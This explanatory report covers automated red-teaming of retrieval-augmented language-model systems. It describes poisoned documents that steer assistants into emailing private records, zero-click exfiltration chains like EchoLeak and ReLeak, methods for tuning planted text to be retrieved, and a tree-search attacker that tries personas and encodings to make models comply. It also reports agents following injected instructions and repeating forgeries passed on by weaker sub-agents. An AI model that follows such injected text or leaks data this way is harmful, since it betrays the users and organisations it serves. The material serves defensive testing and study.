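# Automated red-teaming of retrieval-augmented language-model systems and the ranking of attack paths by risk

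## What is an attack path through a retrieval-augmented system?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers with the help of passages fetched from a document store, the web or a database. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to a team at Facebook AI Research in 2020. RAG appeals to organisations because they can update the answers by changing the documents, without retraining the model. Many RAG systems also use tools, for instance to send messages or edit files.

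In a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, an attacker with no access to the model can still influence it by writing a document that the system later retrieves. Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. In a RAG system, the testers look for attack paths, which are feasible chains of steps from something the attacker controls to a harmful outcome. A large system may have many such paths, so its owner needs to know which to close first.

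### One question, from document to answer

Suppose a company gives its staff a language-model assistant. The assistant can send email and search a shared document store, which holds the staff handbook, project files, personnel records and proposals that suppliers submit through a web form. An employee asks it how many weeks of parental leave the company offers.

The system does most of its work before the question arrives. Software splits each document into chunks. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in chunk size, since a chunk that is too large buries its main point and one that is too small breaks up the meaning. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. An index stores the vectors for fast search.

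When the employee asks the question, the system embeds it too and compares the result with the stored vectors. One common measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector *q* and a chunk vector *d*, the score is

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖),

which is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The retriever keeps the best-scoring passages, and a second model, the reranker, compares them with the question more closely and selects the final few. The system combines these passages with the question and the developer's standing instructions into a single prompt. The language model reads the prompt and writes an answer, or it writes a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out.

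The retrieval score measures how closely a passage resembles the query and carries no information about who wrote the passage or who may read it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that FAISS, a widely used search library, does not track document ownership or write permissions, so the surrounding system has to handle both. If that system indexes a shared wiki page that anyone can edit, anyone can plant text in the index.

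What an attacker can do therefore depends on where that person stands. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish among others a user who can only send prompts and observe outputs, an author of outside content such as web pages, PDFs or emails, and an insider with privileged access to data stores, prompts, logs or settings. For the staff assistant, their powers look like this:

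| Stage | Outsider | Ordinary user | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and indexing documents | The wording of a supplier proposal | Files the user may upload or edit | Which sources enter the index, and their access labels |
| Retrieval and reranking | Indirect influence, by writing text that resembles likely questions | The question, and so the search | Ranking rules, number of passages, permission checks |
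| Building the prompt and generating | The words of any retrieved passage the outsider wrote | The question and the earlier conversation | The standing instructions and the choice of model |
| Answer or tool call | No direct control, but can receive an email the assistant sends | Approval of an action, if the design asks for it | Which tools exist, whose authority they use, what the logs record |

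One person can move between columns. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who begins as an ordinary user, poisons a public web page, waits for the system to retrieve it, and uses the result to gain further access. An attacker's knowledge matters as well as their position. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) sorts attackers by whether they can see inside the model and retriever and by whether they already know some of the data behind the system. A former employee who has no access but remembers the handbook can write a more convincing forgery than a stranger can.

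### Terms for attacks and for risk

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the assistant and indirect when it arrives in retrieved content. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang trace the underlying problem to these systems' use of natural language as data, instruction and evidence at once. Markers in the prompt can label each part, but nothing forces the model to follow the labels. Jailbreaking, often mentioned alongside prompt injection, usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies.

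Poisoning means planting content in a document store or memory so that the system will retrieve it and behave differently. If a poisoned document contains instructions, it is also an indirect prompt injection. It may instead contain only false statements, which a filter that looks for commands is not designed to catch.

A direct attack path starts at an interface the attacker uses, such as the assistant's chat window. An indirect path starts in outside content the system later reads, so the attacker may no longer be active when the harm occurs.

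The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, that succeed under a stated budget and success test. The budget might be five planted documents or a hundred attempts through the chat window. The success test can make a defence look better than it is. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that a refusal normally counts as a failed attack. A defence can therefore bring the ASR close to zero by refusing most questions, including legitimate ones.

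Risk is likelihood combined with impact. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add exposure as a third factor, though one can also treat it as part of likelihood, because an attack that works every time is still unlikely to occur if hardly anyone can reach the starting point. Suppose one path has a 1% chance of succeeding in a year and would cost the company $1 million, while another has a 50% chance and would cost $2,000. The expected losses are $10,000 and $1,000, so ranking the paths by success rate alone would put them in the wrong order.

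### Three paths through the staff assistant

Path A starts when an outsider submits a supplier proposal containing hidden instructions. The company's software indexes the proposal with its other documents. Weeks later, an employee asks about suppliers, the retriever returns the proposal, and the model follows the hidden instructions by looking up a private personnel record and emailing it to an outside address. The employee did nothing wrong and may not notice that the record was sent.

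*EchoLeak* (2025) documents a very similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant that can search a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could send one email and make Copilot leak data from the recipient's session, without the recipient clicking anything. The attack got past a filter for prompt injection and a mechanism that removed suspicious links, then sent the data out through an image request to a Microsoft address that the product's security policy allowed. Aim Labs disclosed the flaw publicly in June 2025, and the paper's timeline records no exploitation outside research.

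In path B the attacker is an ordinary user. An employee asks the assistant for a colleague's disciplinary file, which the employee has no right to open. The assistant finds and summarises the file anyway, because the search runs with the assistant's own authority, which covers the whole store, and the system doesn't check who is asking. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its broad authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which Copilot exposed the content of a confidential document that its owner had supposedly deleted. Path B needs no planted text or trick wording, so a test suite full of clever prompts could miss it.

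Path C ends in a false answer. Someone who can write to the document store, such as a supplier or a disgruntled staff member, adds a document stating that the company has halved its parental leave. The retriever ranks it as highly relevant to the employee's question, and the assistant repeats the claim. The model is working as its designers intended, because it bases its answer on the documents. The damage depends on the subject. A wrong figure for parental leave causes distress and has to be corrected, while a wrong bank account number for a supplier could cost a great deal of money.

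### Why a list of vulnerabilities is not enough

A conventional security review of the staff assistant might produce four findings: supplier proposals enter the index without review, the model sometimes follows instructions in retrieved text, search ignores permissions, and the email tool accepts any address. Most of these have names in published threat taxonomies. A reviewer could rate the severity of each finding and sort the list.

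The sorted list would still leave out which harms an attacker can reach. Path A needs, in order, an unreviewed proposal, a model that follows the instructions in it, access to a private record and an open email tool, and each step supplies what the next one requires. Without the email tool, an attacker using path A as described could not get the record out. Path B needs only the missing permission check. Path C needs a way into the store and a model that treats retrieved text as true, so restricting email would not stop it. The list could also make a weakness look worse than it is. If the store held only text that the company had written and approved, an outsider could not exploit a model that readily follows instructions in documents. Attack graphs, covered later, record these dependencies formally.

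Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that an agent can cause harm through a combination of actions that are each permitted. Chu also objects to sorting threats by type, because two attacks with the same label, such as "adversarial input", may need defences in different parts of the system. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the point about combined actions to EchoLeak, where receiving email and retrieving authorised documents are both normal functions. The violation arises when untrusted text can steer a program that has access to confidential data and an unrestricted way to send it out. Willison (2025), commenting on EchoLeak, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, malicious content and a route for getting the data out.

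Later attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot show why the combination deserves more attention than any single flaw. On December 3, 2026, about eighteen months after the EchoLeak disclosure, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new chains that Cato AI Labs had found in the same product. Like EchoLeak, each used an incoming email to steal data without a click. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), each chain had a different exit for the data. One used an image address, another used a link to a saved file, and the third used code, despite a documented block on outbound traffic. Microsoft had patched all three by November 15, and Cato knew of no real attacks. Closing one exit had evidently left the rest of the path usable with a different exit.

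### PoisonedRAG and the attacks that followed

Path C has a long experimental record, and much of it goes back to *PoisonedRAG*, in which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked how few planted documents it would take to make a RAG system give an answer the attacker chose. They presented the peer-reviewed version at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

Their attack works only if the retriever selects the planted text for the target question and the text then leads the model to the false answer. They wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition. Removing either part weakened the attack. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, text that only repeated the question always reached the prompt but produced the false answer in only 3% of cases. False statements without the part aimed at retrieval produced it in 69%.

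The full attack planted five texts per question and did much better. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model and an attacker who could neither inspect nor query the retriever, it succeeded on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. The document stores held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. Across the eight models that Zou and colleagues tried in this setting, the success rate ranged from 88% to 99%, so the common summary of "over 90%" slightly overstates it for a few of them.

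The system retrieved five passages per question, the same number as the attacker planted. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved passages were the attacker's, so the model rarely saw a true document to compare with the false ones. The experiment also began with the planted texts already in the store, so its success rate does not account for how likely an attacker is to get them there.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack in a test of 13 poisoning methods and 7 defences, and measured a 62% success rate on Natural Questions. Retrieval worked as well as in the original, which suggests that the difference lies in how the model used the passages or in how the two teams counted success. Zou and colleagues searched the response for the false answer as a string of text, while Zhang and colleagues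 had a language model judge the response. When Zhang and colleagues added more documents containing the correct answer, success fell to 11%. Stating each important fact in several places in the store therefore appears to be a fair defence against this attack.

Later attacks need less access. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question, and one version of its method still succeeded half the time in the enlarged store that Zhang and colleagues built. The attack in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single planted document, written as a news-like account of why the old answer no longer holds. Its reported success rates of 61% to 91% come from tests with small models and tiny stores, so they do not show what rate to expect in a company with a million files. For Natural Questions, the index held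 fewer than 130 genuine passages, against 2.7 million in the full collection.

Newer models are still vulnerable to poisoning. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 poisoning scenarios against five models and found success rates from 46.7% (7 of 15) for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% (14 of 15) for Llama 4. These results are enough to show a difference between models, but 15 scenarios are too few to determine its size precisely.

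The evidence on defences is harder to interpret. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, methods that try to detect poisoned text had a negligible effect on most attacks, and methods that combine detection with other measures helped only partly. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) shows that results also depend heavily on how success is measured. Dahal and Xiong took 100 questions from HotpotQA, planted one passage for each, and ran a defence called TrustRAG. The attacker's false answer appeared in 60 responses without the defence and 60 with it. When a language model judged whether each response endorsed the false claim, the count fell from 35 to 11, because many of the defended responses mentioned the claim in order to question it. For path C, the second measure is closer to what an employee would experience. Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector that relies on retrieval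 scores. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when the prompt contained one planted passage, but none when it contained five.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, warn against ranking headline success rates from separate studies because the attacker's access, budget and goal vary between them. Of the 135 studies they review, 64 are mainly about attacks, and 42 of those concern content that the attacker plants before retrieval, where paths A and C begin. Another 56 are mainly about defences, but only four of those put their main control at that point, by checking where documents come from or tracing a bad answer back to its source. Most of the other defence papers try to limit the damage after the planted document is in the store.

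## How do attacker, defender and evaluator agents divide the work of a test?

When a planted document gets into a RAG system's store, the owner needs to know which later step lets it do harm. A test that checks only the final answer can't show this. In November 2025, NVIDIA and the security company Lakera published a method that attacks a system at chosen points inside it and measures the effect at several other points. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and its trial on NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, a RAG system that searches documents and the web and writes a report.

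### The four roles, and which of them existed

Ghosh and colleagues divide the work among four agents. A global safety agent sees the state of the whole system. It generates the test scenarios and sends the other agents company policy, such as which tools they may use and when to involve a person. The other three agents are local and work at particular interfaces between components. The attacker agent inserts harmful content at these interfaces, for example instructions in a retrieved passage or a malformed argument in a tool call. The defender agent protects the same interfaces by limiting a tool's permissions, checking arguments or quarantining suspicious text. The evaluator agent reads the records of each run and scores what happened.

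The attacker and evaluator work first, in a sandbox cut off from outside networks. The developers then remove the attacker, place defences at the weakest points and deploy the system. The evaluator keeps running to alert a person when the system deviates from its intended behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues recommend returning to the sandbox periodically, because a new model or tool can make old results obsolete.

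Much of this was still a plan when the team ran its tests. They left the global agent for future work, and people wrote the scenarios it would have generated. Human testers and a Lakera attacker agent produced the attacks in the main test. The evaluator was a set of scoring programs, one of which used a language model as a judge. The defender was the least agent-like of the three local agents, because the team chose its fixed safety rules and small filtering model and decided where to put them. The study is therefore better evidence about attacking and measuring than about how well a defender agent would choose its own defences.

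### Testing from inside the pipeline

The tested version of AI-Q worked in a fixed order, with no agent deciding which tool to use next or how often to repeat a loop. A user uploaded documents and asked for a report. The system turned the request into several searches, retrieved passages from the documents and the web, and summarised them. It then checked the summary for gaps, ran further searches to fill them, and finalised the report. The same reasoning model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, did the writing at each stage.

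Agent Red Teaming via Probes, or ARP, treats such a system as a graph. The nodes are the parts that process information, such as a search tool or a language model, and the edges are what one part passes to the next. A tester can insert text on an edge and then inspect the output of any later node.

Path A through the staff assistant shows why this helps. Suppose a tester plants a supplier proposal with hidden instructions in the document store, then asks about suppliers, and no personnel record leaves the company. The retriever may have ranked the proposal too low, the reranker may have dropped it, or the model may have read the instructions and ignored them. The tester can't tell which from the outcome alone, so a routine change of retriever could turn a safe result into an unsafe one without warning.

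With ARP, the tester adds the hostile text to the retrieved passages before the model reads them. If the attack still fails, the retriever did not cause the failure. Checking the model's output and then the email tool would show whether the model ignored the instructions or tried to send the record to a blocked address.

An injection probe is software that inserts attack text, and an evaluation probe inspects a node's output. NVIDIA's documentation page *nat.middleware.red_teaming.red_teaming_middleware* describes a working injection probe that wraps a chosen function and alters that function's input or output. The attack text can replace the original text or go at its start, middle or end. Changing a search tool's output imitates a poisoned document, and changing the input to the first step imitates a hostile user.

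A threat snapshot defines each test. The table lists its fields, with an example for path A.

| Field | What it specifies | Example for path A |
|---|---|---|
| Injection probe | Where the hostile text enters | The passages that the retriever returns |
| Evaluation probes | Where the evaluator looks for an effect | The model's answer and its tool calls |
| Attack objective | What the attacker wants | To email a private record to an outside address |
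| Metrics | How to score the result from 0 to 1 | A search of the outgoing email for the record |
| Expected output | What the metric should look for | A dummy personnel record and a test address |

A snapshot has one injection point, as many evaluation points as the tester needs, and no attack text. Adding one attack to it produces a runnable test that Ghosh and colleagues call a threat executable. Keeping attacks separate from snapshots makes it easy to try many attacks on one scenario, or to repeat the scenario after the system changes.

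The idea of a snapshot comes from *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute. Their version freezes an agent at a single call to its language model and stores the model's full input. The stored text is sufficient because the model has no memory of earlier calls. A tester can insert an attack into that text and send it to any model without running the rest of the agent. The study compared 34 models this way and found that those with stronger reasoning tended to be more secure, but larger models were not generally more secure than smaller ones.

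For an attack with several steps, Bazinska and colleagues suggest a chain of snapshots, one for each step the attacker needs. Ghosh and colleagues instead insert the attack once and run the rest of the real pipeline. Separate tests can show that each step is possible, but a full run also shows whether enough of the attack survives one step to cause the next.

### Writing and scoring the attacks

Ghosh and colleagues argue that generic attacks can give false reassurance, since one may fail only because it doesn't suit the application. Sending huge numbers of variants is also impractical when each attempt requires the system to produce a whole research report. Their human testers therefore first wrote attacks for each snapshot, which also confirmed that the objective was achievable and that they could score it. Lakera's attacker agent then produced variants, using a language model trained by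 reinforcement learning to attack agents and libraries of techniques that had worked against other systems. Each snapshot ended up with 20 adapted attacks and one baseline attack.

The scores are useful for comparing parts of the system, or the same system before and after a change. They don't estimate how an average attacker would do, because skilled people prepared the attacks with each scenario in mind.

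Two of the four metrics compare the output with expected text, either exactly or by overlap, and a third detects refusals. An exact search for a phishing link comes close to what this report calls a verifier, a fixed program outside the agents that checks whether the harm occurred. Most objectives were too varied for such a check, so a language model, GPT-4.1, scored the output as 0, 0.5 or 1 for 17 of the 22 snapshots.

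To check the judge, Ghosh and colleagues had people label 99 final reports. The judge gave exactly the same score as the people in 76.8% of cases and came within half a point in 98%. Half a point is the difference between a failed attack and a partial success, so the second figure is weaker evidence of agreement. On average the judge scored the reports at 0.27 and the people at 0.30, so the judge seems to have slightly understated the risk.

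### Would the system retrieve the planted document?

ARP saves time by assuming that retrieval has already gone the attacker's way. For an indirect path, the chance of harm is roughly

P(harm) = P(planted) × P(retrieved | planted) × P(harm | retrieved),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Injecting text after retrieval tests only the last factor. Suppose an attack works in 40% of the cases where the model reads it. If the retriever returns the planted document for one relevant question in a hundred, only 0.4% of those questions end in harm, even once the document is in the store.

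The middle factor can be close to zero or close to one. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested 11 standard search collections and found that retrievers never returned ordinary malicious text in response to natural questions. When the researchers tuned the text for retrieval, the retrievers returned it almost every time, across eight embedding models. The attacker could plant only one item and could not see the other documents. In one of their complete attacks, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and a single poisoned email made GPT-4o leak private access keys in over 80% of trials.

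Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured retrieval alone, on two collections of scientific documents. For each question, they planted five documents that repeated it. With a small pretrained embedding model, at least one planted document reached the top ten for every question. Adding hostile instructions to the documents barely changed the rates, which were 100% in one collection and 98.8% in the other. Attackers could also do quite well without knowing the exact question. In a test of long questions with a different retriever, documents containing two randomly chosen words from the question reached the top ten in 39.5% of cases, and those containing four did so in 89.5%.

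Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeating the question helped only modestly. The size of the collections may explain much of the difference. Sung and colleagues used collections of 5,183 and 3,633 documents, while the largest that Chang and colleagues used had 8.8 million. Sung and colleagues also planted five documents instead of one and counted the top ten results instead of the top five.

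A company can't assume either figure holds for its own document store. It could test whether its retriever returns a planted document, then use ARP to test what happens after retrieval. Both tests should use the same planted text, because wording that helps retrieval may also change how the model responds.

### Where attacks weakened and where they persisted

Ghosh and colleagues gave AI-Q two tasks, a report on cystic fibrosis using 43 medical papers and an analysis of Amazon's 2023 performance using 92 documents, mostly company financial reports. In eight snapshots the attacker was the user, who might ask about making methamphetamine or try to collect people's contact details. In the other 14, the user made a harmless request and the injection probe altered the search results. The goals of these indirect attacks included adding a phishing link, falsifying financial figures and making the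 medical advice discriminatory.

The team ran 21 attacks for each of the 22 snapshots, five times each, for 2,310 executions. They scored every run after the first summary, after reflection and in the final report, making 6,930 measurements. The paper's text gives nine risk categories, but its design table gives eight and names eight. The table also calls the 2,310 runs "threat executables", although by the paper's own definition there were 462 executables, each run five times.

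Direct attacks had a mean risk score of 0.42 at the first summary and 0.44 in the final report. This rise of 0.02 is small, especially with only five runs per attack, so it is safer to conclude that the later stages gave no protection than to call the change amplification, as Ghosh and colleagues do. The score for indirect attacks fell from 0.38 to 0.17, or about 55%. Reductions of 68% and 65%, which Ghosh and colleagues credit to the last two stages, would have left a score of about 0.04. The figures make sense if the two stages reduced the score *to* 68% and then 65% of its previous value.

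A plausible reason for the difference is that a direct attack is the user's own request, which every stage of the pipeline is set up to fulfil, while an indirect attack competes with that request. For example, a stage that edits a summary of cystic fibrosis research may remove a link because it is unrelated to the topic.

Scores for individual attacks varied considerably around the averages. The methamphetamine requests scored about 0.6 at all three measuring points, so safety training that might have stopped them in an ordinary chat did not stop them here. Attacks that inserted unrelated links or phrases usually started strong and then weakened. Even so, 19 of the 22 snapshots had at least one fully successful attack. The exceptions were an attempt to extract the system's internal instructions, an attempt to make the attack copy itself from stage to stage, and one of the two attempts to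 plant false facts.

In one successful attack, the final report contained an image link and an invoice-approval link, and the model had filled in the test user's email address and ID number. If a browser loaded the image, it would send the email address to whoever controlled the server, much as in EchoLeak.

Where attacks are measured could change what a company decides to fix first. Direct and indirect attacks look about equally serious after the first summary, but direct attacks score more than twice as high in the final report. The scores don't account for who could carry out an attack or how much damage it would do. A user has to ask for a dangerous report to get one, whereas a poisoned web page can harm someone who made an ordinary request. Ghosh and colleagues want an assessment that includes such harm to users, and they consider CVSS, the usual severity score for software vulnerabilities,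 insufficient on its own for agents.

### When a stronger model trusts a weaker one

Adding a stage can make an attack more likely to succeed. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records in file stores that also held the genuine record, and asked coding agents questions about them. In one experiment, Claude Code running a strong model, Claude Opus 5, accepted the false claim in 1 of 180 cases when it searched the files itself. When it had to send a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to read the files and report back, it accepted the claim in 75 of 180. When the reader was a second copy of Opus 5, it never accepted the claim.

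The records of those runs suggest that this happened partly because Haiku's reports often left out the clue Opus 5 would have used to detect the forgery. The forgery lacked an identifying line that every genuine record had. Opus 5 pointed this out in all 180 of the runs where it read the files, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96. The omission can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 still gave the wrong answer in 21 of the 96 cases where the report mentioned the missing line. Haiku working alone accepted the false claim in 136 cases, so Opus 5, the stronger model, did filter out some of the errors, though far fewer than it would have avoided by reading the files.

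In a separate simulation, Wang and Mannby had five models combine other agents' findings. The models almost never made the error on their own, but they repeated it in 751 of 757 trials when a corrupted agent reported it. Delegation adds the most risk for forgeries that a careful reader would catch. OpenAI's Codex accepted one kind of forged correction in 172 of 180 cases even when its main model read the files itself, so delegation could add few further errors.

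Unlike these systems, AI-Q used the same model throughout, and many of the indirect attacks on it tried to add material that didn't belong in the report. These two differences may explain why its later stages helped. A forged record, by contrast, looks relevant, so an editor has no obvious reason to cut it. Wang and Mannby also tried planting explicit instructions, and the agents resisted them in every test. For the staff assistant, this suggests that extra stages might do more against the hidden instructions of path A than against the false leave policy of path C. The AI-Q results can't settle this, because the attempts to plant false facts scored low overall.

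### What the defences changed

As a small first fix, Ghosh and colleagues told the model at the final stage not to include links or phrases unrelated to the topic, then repeated four of the indirect snapshots that had worked consistently. The average risk score fell by about half, but in all four at least one attack still succeeded completely, which would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The researchers did not measure whether the instruction made the reports worse, for instance by removing useful references.

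They then ran a larger test of harmful requests from users. A DeepSeek model turned real research topics into 2,200 requests, 200 in each of 11 categories such as violence and hate. One request was for a neuroscience report arguing that some ethnic groups were genetically inferior. The defences were safety rules in the prompts for the earlier stages and a small filtering model, Qwen3Guard, at the final stage. Together they cut the attack success rate from 24.0% to 3.7%. Harmful content also spread to fewer stages. Some requests for personal information and unauthorised advice still got through.

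The two tests used different attacks, subjects and judges, so comparing the 24.0% starting point with the earlier test's higher scores of about 0.6 for methamphetamine requests doesn't show whether AI-Q had improved.

This second test also shows why it helps to keep the roles separate. Ghosh and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family than the one inside AI-Q. They kept the filtering model out of the judging because it was one of the defences and would overlook the same attacks it had missed as a filter. The three models they considered as judges agreed with one another only 66% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the fall from 24.0% to 3.7% is too large for a fair amount of judging error to erase. They report little loss in AI-Q's ability to complete its tasks but give no figure.

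In both tests, people reviewed the results and decided what to repair. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Microsoft and two universities, gives more of this work to agents. It looks for failures in how agents work together, whether or not anyone is attacking them. In one example, several customer-service agents each give the same customer a refund within their own limit, but the total exceeds the company's cap.

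Researchers remove any labels that would give away the answer from the record of a run, and an auditor agent then reads the record. It finds where a company rule first failed, cites the steps that prove it, and states what has to change. A repair agent edits the workflow. A reviewer agent compares the old and new versions and can reject the repair, which guards against fixing the reported failure by breaking something else. If the reviewer approves, the system runs again and the auditor checks the result.

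Ma and colleagues also record separately whether a failure occurred, whether it reached the final decision and whether a later step stopped it. These records would be a useful addition to the AI-Q scores, because a score of zero in the final report could mean either that the first model ignored the attack or that the attack succeeded until the last stage removed it. The owner has more reason to worry about the second case, since the system depends on that last stage continuing to work.

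### The released traces and the limits of a fixed pipeline

NVIDIA released 10,796 traces from the AI-Q tests. Each trace is the full record of one run, including the inputs, outputs and tool calls. The security part has 2,596 attack runs without defences and 2,600 with them, and the part on harmful content has 2,200 of each. Each part also has 400 additional attack runs and 200 harmless ones. Other researchers can score these runs with a different judge without paying for thousands of new research reports. The set is less useful for measuring how often a defence blocks legitimate work, because only 400 of the traces come from harmless requests.

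The method is now available as open-source software. According to Lakera, version 1.4 of NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit includes the red-teaming tools and a sample shop assistant to try them on. The software reports the average, lowest and highest score for each scenario, so developers can compare results before and after a fix. The sample assistant is a single agent, and the evaluator checks only its final response, so the report can show that an attack worked but not where in the process the attack gained or lost strength. Developers of larger systems can add more measuring points.

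AI-Q's fixed order made those comparisons easy because every run passed the same three measuring points. In a system that chooses its own next step, an attack might make the agent skip a check or stop early, so some runs would never reach a measuring point. The test also left out attacks that misuse a tool to send or delete something, because AI-Q's search tools could only read. Ghosh and colleagues list attacks spread over a long conversation and attacks that depend on timing as further gaps.

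AI-Q no longer works in a fixed order. NVIDIA's *aiq-agent*, a software listing updated in May 2026, describes a first step that decides whether a question needs quick or deep research. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the quick route is a single loop of tool calls, while the deep route has a coordinating agent that can call a planner, a group of researchers and a writer. An attack on the quick route may therefore pass through fewer of the later stages that weakened indirect attacks in 2025. To test this, a tester would need evaluation probes on both routes and a snapshot in which the attacker tries to influence which route is chosen.

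## How does an attacker agent search for new attacks on a running system?

In the AI-Q tests, people wrote the first attacks and an attacker agent produced variants. An agent can also run the whole search by trying an attack, reading the response and using the result to choose the next attempt. Often it can only send inputs and observe outputs, because the target is someone else's running service. Agents that can read the source code have other methods, which the next section covers. The number of possible attack texts is practically unlimited and every attempt takes time and money, so the agent needs a way to decide which attempts are worth making.

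In *MIRROR*, published in June 2026, Singh, Murillo and colleagues at Fujitsu describe an agent they built to attack RAG systems that read images as well as text and choose their own tools.

### A tree of drafts

The simplest search, used by the 2023 method PAIR, keeps one draft of an attack and has a language model rewrite it after each failure. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) writes several variations of each draft, drops those that have strayed from the goal, and continues from the others.

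MIRROR searches for attacks using Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is a first draft of the attack. Each branch is an edit that produces a new draft, for instance by rewording the text, adopting a persona, encoding the words or splitting a request over several turns. In each round, MIRROR follows the most promising branches to a draft it hasn't examined, estimates how well that draft would work, and adds the score to the record of each edit that led there.

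The difficulty is in choosing the branch. A program that always picks the edit with the best record may miss a better one that it has barely tried. MIRROR chooses the edit *a\** with the highest total in this formula:

*a\**(*s*) = argmax over *a* of [ *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*a* | *s*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)) ]

Here *s* is the current draft, with any conversation so far, and *a* is a possible edit. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average score the edit has received from this draft. *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has visited the draft, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times it chose the edit there. *P*(*a* | *s*), the prior, is an advance estimate of how promising the edit is. The constant *c* sets the weight of exploration, and MIRROR uses √2. The second term is large for an edit that looks promising but has rarely been tried, and it shrinks as the search tries the edit more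 often. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) credits the rule to Rosin in 2011 and a later refinement to Silver and colleagues in 2017.

Suppose MIRROR is testing the staff assistant's chat window and trying to obtain a dummy personnel record. In this example, which uses invented numbers, it has visited the current draft nine times and can make three edits.

| Edit | Prior *P* | Times chosen | Average score *Q* | Exploration term | Total |
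|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword as a routine request | 0.6 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Adopt a persona | 0.3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Encode the text | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The persona's exploration term is 1.41 × 0.3 × √9 / (1 + 3) = 0.32. The persona has the highest total, so the search tries it again. If the result is a flat refusal, which scores 0, the persona's average falls from 0.50 to 0.375 and its total falls to 0.64. The total for rewording rises slightly, to 0.75, because the draft now has ten visits, so the search tries rewording next, even though its average score is still lower.

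Earlier attacker agents used parts of this design. *AgentVigil* (2025) used tree search to choose which injection to alter next, and *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, used a language model to predict how the target would respond. MIRROR adds a memory and a rule against copying from it.

### The memory, the simulator and the ban on copies

MIRROR's priors come from attacks that worked before. For each new case, it retrieves the five stored attacks most similar to the current goal and draft. Each stored attack has tags for the tactics it used, and a fixed table links the tags to edits. The prior for an edit is

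*P*(*a* | *s*) ∝ ε + Σ exp(β σ*ⱼ*),

where the sum covers the retrieved attacks whose tags point to edit *a*. The symbol σ*ⱼ* is the cosine similarity of stored attack *j* to the present case, and β is a positive constant that gives closer matches more weight. The small number ε keeps every edit possible. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the program scales the priors to add up to one.

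The memory starts with the 36,192 attacks in the first version of ART-SafeBench, a dataset that Singh and colleagues released. They had one model propose attacks, another predict the target's response and a third judge the result, and they kept only the attacks judged successful. The dataset's current version has 41,815 records.

Most rounds of the search query GPT-5 mini, which is cheaper, instead of the real target. GPT-5 nano then scores the response. A flat refusal scores 0, a softer refusal 0.3, partial compliance 0.5, a made-up answer 0.6 and full compliance 1. Only full compliance meets the 0.7 threshold for success, but the lower scores help the search distinguish attempts that nearly worked from those with little promise.

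A rule called the Novelty Gate rejects copied attacks before they are simulated. It compares each candidate with the benchmark's attacks, the five attacks retrieved from memory and every attack the search has already accepted in the session. One comparison ignores differences in spacing, and another keeps only letters and digits, converted to lower case. The agent can therefore borrow tactics from the retrieved attacks but can't copy their text.

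At the end of its search, MIRROR sends its best candidates to the real target, and only success there counts. For each text case, it can run up to 24 simulations of up to six steps each and send up to eight queries to the target. For each image case, the limits are 16 simulations, five steps and five queries. The search can discard up to 12 duplicate starting drafts.

### Results on four attack surfaces

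Singh and colleagues tested MIRROR against a general RAG assistant in four ways. They compared MIRROR with different methods on different attack surfaces, because most existing attackers handle only text.

| Attack surface | Cases | MIRROR | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
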